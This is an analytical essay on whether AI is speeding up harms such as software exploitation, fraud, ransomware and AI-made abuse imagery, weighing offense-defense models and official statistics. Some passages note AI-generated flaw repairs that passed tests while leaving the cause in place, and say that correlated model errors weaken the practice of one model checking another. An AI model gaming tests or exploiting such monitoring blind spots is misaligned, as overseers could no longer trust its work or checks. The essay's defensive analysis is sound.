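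*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

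Errors in the tests may account for some of this agreement. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will count as making the same mistake. Mistakes on exams are also very different from bad advice or unsafe code, for which nobody has a comparable measurement. Still, developers train their models on much of the same text by similar methods, so it would be surprising if the models made similar mistakes only on exams.

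Having one model check another's work is a common precaution, but it is less effective when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 5% of dangerous software flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same flaw one time in 400. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both miss it about one time in 38, so the second model catches roughly half of what the first one missed instead of 95%.

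## Whether defence grows as fast as attack

More attempts lead to more harm only if defence fails to keep up. Email filters, security updates and bank checks lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, and defenders can use AI to improve them. A model that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for the company that wrote the software.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the advantage can pass from attackers to defenders as both sides spend more, even if neither outspends the other. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is worth far more than twice as much. More spending can therefore favour defenders by letting them close all the gaps.

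They apply this to zero-days, which are software flaws that the developer does not yet know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. Defenders fix whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed:

**flaws attackers can use = A × (1 − D ÷ N)**

For a program with 1,000 flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
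|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so better search tools help attackers. Attackers do best when each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point, defenders have already fixed most of the flaws that attackers find.

In the model, the two searches are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than in the table, so the similarity between AI models, which makes them poor at checking each other's work, could help here. New flaws are a bigger problem for defenders, who can find nearly all flaws only if they find them faster than programmers add them.

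Some defences never close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. If each defensive missile has an 80% chance of hitting its target, a ship that fires one at each of ten incoming missiles lets two through on average. Against 100 missiles, it fires ten times as many of its own and still lets 20 through. An email filter that misses a fixed share of fraudulent messages has the same weakness. Defenders have better long-term prospects with software, because a fix can remove a weak point for good, whereas a fraudster can always try another story on the same person.

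### One more layer of defence

Most organisations have several layers of defence. An intruder may have to get past an email filter, a password, a second login check and a program that watches for unusual activity. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Lohn (2026) calculates how much these layers help against a very large number of attempts.

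Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past any one defence, n the number of defences, and N the number of attempts. If all of these are independent, one attempt gets past every defence with probability pⁿ. The chance L that at least one attempt succeeds is then:

**L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ**

When L and pⁿ are both small, this simplifies to:

**N ≈ L ÷ pⁿ**

Here N is the number of attempts it takes to bring the chance of a breach up to L. Suppose each defence lets through one attempt in ten (p = 0.1) and an organisation will accept a 5% chance of a breach (L = 0.05). Three defences can withstand about 50 attempts, and each additional defence multiplies that number by ten, so four can withstand about 500.

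Weak defences can protect a system well when combined. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. By the same formula, 25 such defences would keep the chance at about 0.1% against a million attempts. But adding defences costs money and gets in the way of people's work, as Lohn acknowledges.

The formula does not fit older mass attacks well. If a worm sends a million identical copies of itself to one computer, a defence that stops the first copy usually stops them all. A language model can vary each attempt, which makes the attempts closer to independent, so extra attempts help the attacker more.

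### When one method passes every layer

The calculation is also wrong if a single method gets past all the defences. For example, a thief with an administrator's password may be able to switch off the other defences. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses such a method, and the rest must get past each layer as before.

| Layers | Attempts for a 5% chance of a breach | Same, if one attempt in 1,000 passes every layer |
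|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | about 25 |
| 4 | 500 | about 45 |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 50 |
| 6 | 50,000 | about 50 |

After the fourth layer, further layers add almost nothing. This matters because the suspected ShinyHunters members got into most of their victims' systems with stolen keys and passwords. To protect itself from such thieves, an organisation needs defences that still work against someone with a valid login, such as a daily limit on how much data one account can copy.

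### Attackers who learn

In Lohn's formula, an attacker who fails at the third layer starts again at the first and remembers nothing. Lohn also considers one who, having broken a layer, can get past it every time. Such an attacker needs about n(1 − p) ÷ p attempts on average. With p = 0.1:

| Layers | Average attempts if the attacker forgets | Average attempts if the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
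| 3 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 36 |

A fourth layer costs the forgetful attacker 9,000 more attempts and the one who learns only nine.

Defenders then have to notice the attacker in time. If they have a 5% chance of spotting each attempt, an attacker who learns gets through three layers unseen about one time in four. Lohn's example of a good defence has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, with the same 5% chance of detection. Even if 100,000 separate attackers try, there is less than a 5% chance that any of them gets through. Doubling either the number of layers or the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million. This assumes defenders who catch an attacker repair every layer the attacker has broken, and attackers don't tell each other what they have learned.

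The spying group that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence came close to being this kind of attacker. Its AI agents automatically rebuilt any malicious software that security products detected and put the new version on a temporary server for the next operation. The group's human members stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

Security companies used to slow spies down each time they learned to recognise a tool, because somebody had to write a new one. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted this work onto defenders, who may now have to keep producing new detections for a tool that changes by itself. Some of the group's software also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so new detections would not have reached them.

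This is a single case involving skilled attackers. Anthropic says only that attackers could "in theory" outpace defenders this way, and it gives no figures for how quickly either side worked. Rebuilding a program also helps mainly against products that recognise it by its code. A program that steals mailboxes still has to copy them, however often spies rewrite it, and defenders can watch for the copying.

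### More than 100,000 flaws

Software flaws are a good test of these arguments because public bodies count them. These bodies recorded more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the figure, says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI.

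Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck says this share has stayed steady, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Defenders may still be falling behind, because at a steady share the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles. Cornelißen also gives another count, with 48,150 flaws for 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 up to 14 November. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the first group and 1,370 of the second.

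The share may not have been steady either. Miravi's forum post *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reproduces a news report that puts VulnCheck's 2025 count at 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1%. The number of exploited flaws has more than tripled if that count is comparable with the 2026 figure, but it may not be, since attackers could have started to exploit some of the 2025 flaws after VulnCheck published its report.

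Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts far fewer exploited flaws but also shows an increase. It covers January to August, when the number of new flaws recorded each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth as almost 100%, which probably compares different periods.

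Counts of exploited flaws are a poor measure of damage, because a flaw that a spy used once against one ministry counts the same as one that criminals used against 100,000 companies. Still, attackers appear to have used more flaws in 2026 than in 2025 by both sets of figures, so defenders' extra work does not seem to have reduced attackers' options yet.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would predict this for the early stage, when both sides are finding more flaws and neither has found most of them. But the increase may have a different cause. Google attributes it mostly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that developers have already announced and fixed, rather than to new zero-days. Attackers can find these flaws by comparing a program before and after an update, and Google's researchers found that they are getting better at doing this with AI. A fix can therefore reveal a flaw to attackers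 before many people have installed the update. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders have found it.

### Found but not fixed

Anthropic's public records show how far repair can fall behind discovery. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and researchers use its most capable models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose developers are often volunteers. It lists many of these findings in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's analysis of the figures for 2 November:

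| | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Not yet reported to developers | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Developers had therefore fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws they knew about from the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws since September but recorded only 15 more fixes.

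The ledger understates what defenders have achieved. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 alone, almost twice the ledger's total after seven months. Mozilla has paid staff and automated systems for testing and releasing updates, which many open-source projects lack.

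Defenders spend much of their time checking reports of possible flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says models found under 20% of the flaws in one standard test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But in six months the company's staff checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. At that pace, the other 23,000 would take them almost two more years.

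In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans, leaving the developers to sort through the results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. He analysed 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws, while six were real but minor. A volunteer spends part of an evening checking each false report, which the model's owner can produce at very little cost.

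Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of a fix into finding a possible flaw, checking it, preparing a repair, and reviewing and releasing the repair. Suppose 1,000 possible flaws cost $10 each to find and $100 each to check. Half turn out to be real, and each of those costs $500 to repair and release. The total is $360,000, or $720 per fix. If AI found the flaws for free, each fix would still cost $700. Cheaper discovery alone saves defenders little because it is a small part of the total cost, as writing is for some fraudsters.

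AI can also repair security flaws, but not yet dependably. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) describes a 2026 test at the password company 1Password in which ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair six serious, complicated flaws. A repair succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing anything else the program did. Both models seldom managed this. They often repaired only some of the dangerous code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Results on six difficult flaws are a poor guide to how well AI repairs ordinary ones, and the makers of both models have since released stronger ones.

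Slow repair can undo the long-term advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect for defenders. If defenders fix only a share r of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the formula becomes:

**flaws attackers can use = A × (1 − r × D ÷ N)**

Suppose the defenders of the program with 1,000 flaws fix only half of what they find in time (r = 0.5), rather than all of it. Attackers can then use 375 flaws instead of 250 when each side finds 500, and 500 instead of none when each side finds all 1,000. The number of usable flaws never falls as both sides find more. If both sides search equally well, better search tools can reduce that number only when defenders fix more than half of their discoveries in time.

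### A week to attack, three months to repair

Developers' fixes protect nobody until people install them. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers who exploit a flaw usually start within seven days of its announcement. The figures come from different companies and probably cover different flaws, but that alone can't explain a gap of about 11 weeks.

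Lohn's paper shows why relative speed matters. Suppose an intruder has to break through five defences, and defenders detect intruders at a steady rate. If defenders take, on average, as long to detect an intruder as the intruder takes to break one defence, the intruder gets through all five undetected about 0.7% of the time. If both sides become twice as fast, the chance per attempt stays the same, although the attacker can make more attempts. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, the chance rises about twelvefold, to about 8%.

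Defenders can slow attackers down as well as speed themselves up. If an account locks after five wrong passwords, an AI agent that could try a thousand a second gets only five guesses. Defenders can also limit how fast anyone can copy files, or require a person to approve risky actions.

Defenders can also choose what to fix first. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. If an organisation knew in advance which 1.4% of flaws attackers would use, it could urgently fix about 1,400 instead of 100,000, and most of those would be in software it doesn't have. Nobody can predict this perfectly, but defenders can check which flaws criminals are already using and which of their own computers can be reached from the internet.

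### The warning of a "patch wave"

The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, expects a difficult period first. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that AI tools are making skilled people more likely to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers mistakes that have built up in software over decades. The agency also cautioned that some old systems may be impossible to secure.

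The advice to prepare for a rush implies that many organisations are currently too slow, though Whitehouse did not say outright that attackers will gain more than defenders in the short term. The NCSC has seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, mostly against known weaknesses, which fits this concern.

Pesoli and colleagues argue the defenders' side. Searching for serious software flaws used to require expensive specialists, and the buyers who publicly offered the most money wanted to use the flaws for attacks. In 2024 one broker offered $5–7 million for a way to break into iPhones. AI now lets ordinary developers search all of their own code cheaply. It does not make a finished attack equally cheap, because an attacker may have to combine several flaws, avoid detection and make the attack work reliably on other people's devices.

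Some figures support them. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered, and one of its researchers said that AI was helping research more than attacks (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 officially recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But Google's figures suggest that attackers have less need to discover flaws themselves, since they can wait for flaws to be announced and exploit them before most people update.

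Both sides of this disagreement can be right about different years. The flaws AI is finding now are mostly old, and each one developers fix is gone for good. If developers also use AI to check new code before they release it, the supply of flaws could eventually shrink. The 2026 figures do not show this happening yet, and they suggest that the timing will depend more on how fast people repair and update software than on how well models find flaws.

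### Who can use AI to defend themselves

A large bank can pay engineers to run the best models, check the reports and install fixes within days. A dentist with six computers cannot do this, but also holds private records, and attackers now have the resources to try both.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 10% chance of a breach in a year, so about 100 are breached. Suppose AI then halves that chance for the organisations that use it for defence and doubles it for the rest.

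| Organisations with AI defence | Breaches among them | Breaches among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 140 | 155 |
| 667 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 900 | 45 | 20 | 65 |

In this example, total breaches fall only if more than two thirds of the organisations have the new defences. Breaches could rise even if every large organisation became much safer, because there are far more small ones. Attackers may also switch from well-defended targets to the others, and the table does not account for this.

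Defenders' access to good models is part of the problem. Anthropic limits who may use its strongest models for security work, and in October it reorganised its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The limits keep some criminals out, but a small security team may find it harder than a large company to qualify.

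Many people can benefit from AI without using it themselves. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, automatic updates can protect users who have never heard of the flaw. Email providers can also improve their filters for all their customers at once. The dentist is therefore fairly well placed to benefit if the office uses common software that updates itself.

People who depend on software that nobody repairs are the worst placed to defend themselves. The maker of a hospital scanner may have stopped issuing updates, or the developer of a browser add-on with 500 users may no longer answer email. Obscurity now protects such software less, so its users may be able to protect themselves only by disconnecting or replacing it.

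## Which risks are growing faster

The supply of AI that people could misuse grows several-fold a year. Most kinds of recorded harm grow far more slowly. AI-made sexual images are the clearest exception. Part of the gap is real, because most attempts at misuse still fail or run into other obstacles, and part comes from how people count.

### People, computers and the length of a task

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, estimates that about 6 billion people were online in 2025, roughly 4% more than a year earlier. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the number of internet users can rise by only a little over a third before everyone is online. After that, it can grow only as fast as the population.

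The number of AI users has the same upper limit as the number of internet users but is further below it. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to over 1.2 billion in early December 2026, or about 70% a year.

Population does not limit the number of models at work, since one person can run many copies. The limit is computing power:

**copies running at once = total computing power ÷ computing power each copy needs**

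Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total computing power of the world's AI chips was doubling about every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year). At that rate, a stock of chips that can run a million copies of an agent today could grow within three years to one that can run 36 million, or 72 million if better software also halved the computing power each copy needs. Limits on chip production, electricity and money will slow this growth at some point, but they don't set a fixed ceiling as population does for internet users.

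Each copy can also do more. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a model that can complete one-hour tasks would be followed two years later by one that can complete eight-hour tasks.

| | Growth per year | Main limit |
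|---|---|---|
| People online | about 4% | World population |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | about 70% | World population |
| Computing power for AI | about 230% | Chips, electricity and money |
| Length of hacking task a model completes | about 180% | No fixed limit |

These rates describe what people could do with AI, and most AI use is harmless. Longer tasks also do not necessarily lead to larger losses. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use tests on a practice company network as their best public measure of hacking ability, but they caution that these tests do not directly estimate how often real crimes succeed.

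### Losses reported to the FBI

The longest useful series on harm comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where victims, mostly American, report online crime themselves.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 467,000 | $3.5 billion | $7,500 |
| 2022 | 801,000 | $10.3 billion | $12,900 |
| 2024 | 860,000 | $16.6 billion | $19,300 |
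| 2025 | 1,009,000 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, so almost all the growth up to 2022 came before people could use it. Losses grew by about 43% a year from 2019 to 2022 and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the earlier rate had continued, losses in 2025 would have been about $30 billion.

The series does not support the claim that fraud sped up after chatbots arrived. It also doesn't show that AI saved Americans $9 billion, because the pandemic pushed people online in 2020 and the cryptocurrency boom gave fraudsters a new way to take large sums.

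For 2025 the FBI also counted about 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893 million, or roughly 4% of total reported losses. The FBI has no comparable figure for 2024, so nobody can calculate a growth rate. The count also depends on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. Victims cannot tell whether a model wrote a well-written scam email, and they may blame AI when a clumsy fake video was part of a scam that would have worked without it.

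Even if AI caused all of that $893 million, the remaining losses would still have grown by about 20% in 2025, so most of the growth that year came from complaints with no recorded link to AI.

A small category of losses can grow very fast for years before it shows in the total. Suppose AI-linked losses start at $0.9 billion and double every year, while other losses start at $20 billion and grow by 20% a year. Total losses would grow by 23% in the first year, 26% in the second and 29% in the third. These rates are well within the usual year-to-year variation, although AI-linked losses would have grown eightfold.

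The FBI also sees only a small part of the problem. Anterola and colleagues treat its 2024 figure as a lower bound and use a much larger estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including spending on defence: about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added $50 billion a year, the increase would be too small to detect in an estimate this uncertain.

### Images of child sexual abuse

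The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its analysts examine each video and decide whether it is illegal under British law and whether AI made it.

This is the steepest rise in any series in which people checked the individual cases. The obvious cause is that video models became good enough during that time to produce realistic scenes. The multiple, about 265, means little because the starting number was so small. One offender can make hundreds of videos, and the charity's analysts may find them all at once on a single website. The analysts may also mistake the most realistic AI videos for recordings, which would make the count too low.

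The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The reports came from members of the public and from technology companies, which US law requires to report abuse images they find.

The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had searched material it collected to train AI models and found existing abuse images in it. A report counts as connected with AI if the image was in training data, if a user uploaded it to a chatbot, or if a model made it. The rise in 2025 therefore came mostly from Amazon's search, and is weak evidence of how many new abuse images people made with AI.

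### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Volunteers and editors decide what to include, and they can include only what somebody has reported. More journalists now write about AI, so the count could rise even if harm did not.

An incident is also a poor unit of measurement, because one forged video of a mayor can count the same as the millions of sexualised images that Grok posted in under two weeks.

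The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. One entry, *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026), records the publication of a police report. The monitor therefore counts a year of crime across a continent as a single incident, dated to the week when newspapers covered the report.

### Interpol's 55%

For its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, INTERPOL, the international police organisation, surveyed 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. According to the report, 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI "in some capacity, 47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently".

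The 55% is probably the share of countries whose police said they saw AI at least occasionally, rather than a share of cases. "Occasionally" can describe a country's cases as a whole but not a single case, and the accompanying chart also lists the answers "rarely", "never" and "not sure". The percentages also fit a count of 36 countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and three of 36 is 8%.

The share of cases involving AI could be far lower. Suppose each of the 36 countries had 1,000 cases, and AI featured in 10% of cases in the 17 "occasional" countries, half of cases in the three "frequent" countries and none elsewhere. AI would then feature in 3,200 of the 36,000 cases, or about 9%.

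The claim that AI drives cybercrime in Africa began as a survey answer about how often police notice AI, and it became stronger each time somebody repeated it. INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI "is enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The next day, Muncaster (2026), in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*, wrote of "AI-driven cybercrime".

Police may not be able to recognise AI-made content either. In the same survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and INTERPOL adds that most frontline officers have no training in recognising such content.

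INTERPOL also reports that losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss was about $5,500 per victim in both years, so the increase in losses comes from the number of victims. These victim counts closely match those INTERPOL announced for two police operations, Serengeti in 2024 and Serengeti 2.0 in 2025. If the counts come from those operations, the increase may mean only that the later one was bigger.

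INTERPOL attributes the increase mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated manipulation, but it publishes no breakdown that could be used to check this. It puts the actual damage in 2025 at $5 billion or more, about ten times the recorded losses. When so little of the damage is recorded, a modest improvement in recording can look like a large increase in crime.

### Ransomware and the 84%

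CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) reports in its first sentence that 84% of surveyed victims had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals used AI, a narrower claim than its headline makes. The figure comes from an annual survey of IT and security professionals by Semperis (2026), a company that sells protection against such attacks.

The share of victims who encounter AI can be much larger than the share of attacks that use it, because one organisation may suffer several attacks in a year. If every victim suffered four attacks, and each attack had a 37% chance of involving AI, 84% of victims would encounter AI at least once (1 − 0.63⁴).

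Victims also have to guess what the attackers did on the attackers' own computers. A victim may find an AI program that the attackers left behind, but a phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model polished it.

In July, Palmer (2026) reported in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* on a survey by Proofpoint, another security company, that asked a different question. It found that 65% of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. But Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", although it had improved the attacks that lead to it (Greenberg, *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*).

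Attack counts rose much less than those percentages might suggest, at least until mid-2026. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company Malwarebytes counted 8% more ransomware attacks in 2025 than in 2024, and found that intrusions by people at a keyboard still dominated. The number of gangs may be growing faster. S-RM, a company that helps organisations after attacks, dealt with 67 groups in 2025, up from 58, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). S-RM also found that gangs were splitting up, so some of the new groups may be pieces of old ones.

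Meanwhile the gangs seem to get less from each victim. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) gives results from a yearly survey by the security company Sophos:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ransom demand | $2 million | $1.32 million | $698,000 |
| Median ransom payment | – | $1 million | $769,000 |
| Share of victims who paid | 56% | 49% | 48% |

If attacks rose by 8% while payments and the share of victims who paid changed as in the last two columns, the gangs' income would have fallen by about a fifth. This estimate is rough, because the surveys cover different periods and a median barely reflects the few enormous payments that can make up most of the total. But it does show that attempts can rise while damage falls.

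More recent figures are worse. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) records 38% more reported ransomware incidents in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The share of cases that began with a flaw in an internet-facing service doubled, from 14% to 28%. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) had found the opposite trend over the previous year, with exploited flaws falling by 14 percentage points to 18% of cases, behind malicious emails and phishing. A single quarter is too short to establish a trend, but the change fits the British warnings about automated attacks since September.

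### Crimes that used AI and crimes that AI caused

Suppose gangs carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks and use AI in 840 of them. In 800 of these, they only use a chatbot to translate the ransom note and would have attacked anyway. The other 40 exploit a flaw the gangs could not have found without an AI model. AI was used in 84% of the attacks but caused 4% of them.

**share caused by AI = share that used AI × share of those that would not have happened without it**

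Surveys measure the first share on the right but almost never the second. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, the first share will approach 100% and become less informative, just as nearly every fraud now involves a phone or a computer.

AI can also add harm by making attacks worse that would have happened anyway. If it made each of the 800 other attacks 10% more harmful, it would add as much harm as 80 ordinary attacks, twice the harm of the 40 it caused. The share of attacks caused by AI can therefore understate its effect, and the share that used AI will usually overstate it.

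The same problem affects growth rates. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks last year, 100 of them with AI, and 1,080 this year, 200 of them with AI. Attacks with AI doubled, but the total rose by only 8%, and attacks without AI fell from 900 to 880 because some criminals switched to AI.

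### Nine imagined crimes

Researchers can instead estimate the harm from the same crime with and without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) does this for nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to governments spying on each other. It uses the four factors introduced at the start: actors, attempts, chance of success and damage.

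For each scenario, they first estimated yearly losses from data that mostly predates criminals' wide use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had full access to models that could solve certain tasks from hacking tests. One version assumed models that scored as well as the best ones of autumn 2025, and another assumed models that could solve every task.

Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The process took so long that Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts for all nine scenarios. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

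Estimated losses rose with the AI of 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. They rose further with models that could solve every test. No single factor dominated, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change. The simulated experts gave the risk of arrest and a lack of equipment as reasons. This fits the evidence that other steps hold attackers back when writing takes less effort.

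The researchers used logarithms to divide the increase in losses among factors that multiply. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and triples the damage per successful attack, losses rise sixfold. They would attribute 39% of that increase to the additional attackers (log 2 ÷ log 6) and 61% to the greater damage.

Losses fell in the other two scenarios, government spying and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues turned three guesses about a quantity into an average:

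**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

If the guesses without AI are 1, 10 and 100, the weighted average is 23.5. If a simulated expert gives 5, 10 and 15 with AI, the weighted average is 10. The estimated harm falls by more than half, although the most likely value is still 10.

The seven-out-of-nine result also doesn't represent cybercrime as a whole, because the researchers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. None of the tests measured the ability to deceive people, which matters most in phishing. In the one scenario where both groups made estimates, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

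Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and call the results illustrative rather than a forecast. The study is better evidence about how harm might grow than about how much it has grown. AI seemed to raise the number of gangs attacking small companies but hardly change the number attacking large ones. This may be the study's most useful result, because small companies also have the least money for defence.

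### From the firmest evidence to the weakest

Faster growth is easiest to establish where AI makes the harmful thing itself, because its role is clear. It is hardest to establish where AI is one of many tools used, or where the harm has not happened yet.

| Kind of harm | Is it growing faster because of AI? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images, of adults and children | Yes | Counts depend on who looks and where |
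| Automated break-ins through known weaknesses | Probably, since about September 2026 | No count of attacks or losses |
| Fraud | Some growth is likely, but losses grew faster before chatbots | Victims rarely know whether AI was used |
| Ransomware | Unclear | More attacks, but smaller payments |
| Political deception | Little sign of it | Small effects on votes are hard to detect |
| Biological attacks | No recorded harm to measure | Evidence comes only from tests of ability |

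The risks in the table are ordered by the strength of the evidence, and ordering them by the size of the danger could give a very different result. A biological attack is last because a count that has stayed at zero has no measurable growth rate, yet one successful attack could do more damage than everything above it in the table. Fraud is in the middle, but losses are already so large that a 5% increase from AI would add over $1 billion a year in the FBI's figures alone.

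Break-ins rank above fraud because several kinds of evidence suggest they are growing faster. The British cyber agency has seen more AI-assisted attacks, attackers are exploiting more software flaws each month, and the hacking experiment showed that an agent makes ordinary testers much more capable. Experiments on fraud show that AI makes emails cheaper to produce and sometimes better, but recorded losses do not yet show a matching change.

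### The missing world without AI

Anterola and colleagues work out the marginal risk of AI for each kind of attack and add up the results. But nobody can observe how much harm there would have been without AI, and the trend from before AI is a poor substitute, as the FBI's figures show. Researchers therefore need to compare otherwise similar places or groups that AI reached at different times.

Suppose fraud in one country rises from $100 million to $150 million after AI models become good at writing its language. In a similar country, where models still write the local language badly, fraud rises from $100 million to $130 million. If fraud would otherwise have grown equally in both, the estimated effect of AI is $20 million. But that estimate is too high if gangs moved $5 million of fraud from the second country to the first because AI made it easier there. Without that move, the totals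 would have been $145 million and $135 million, so AI added $10 million, half the estimate.

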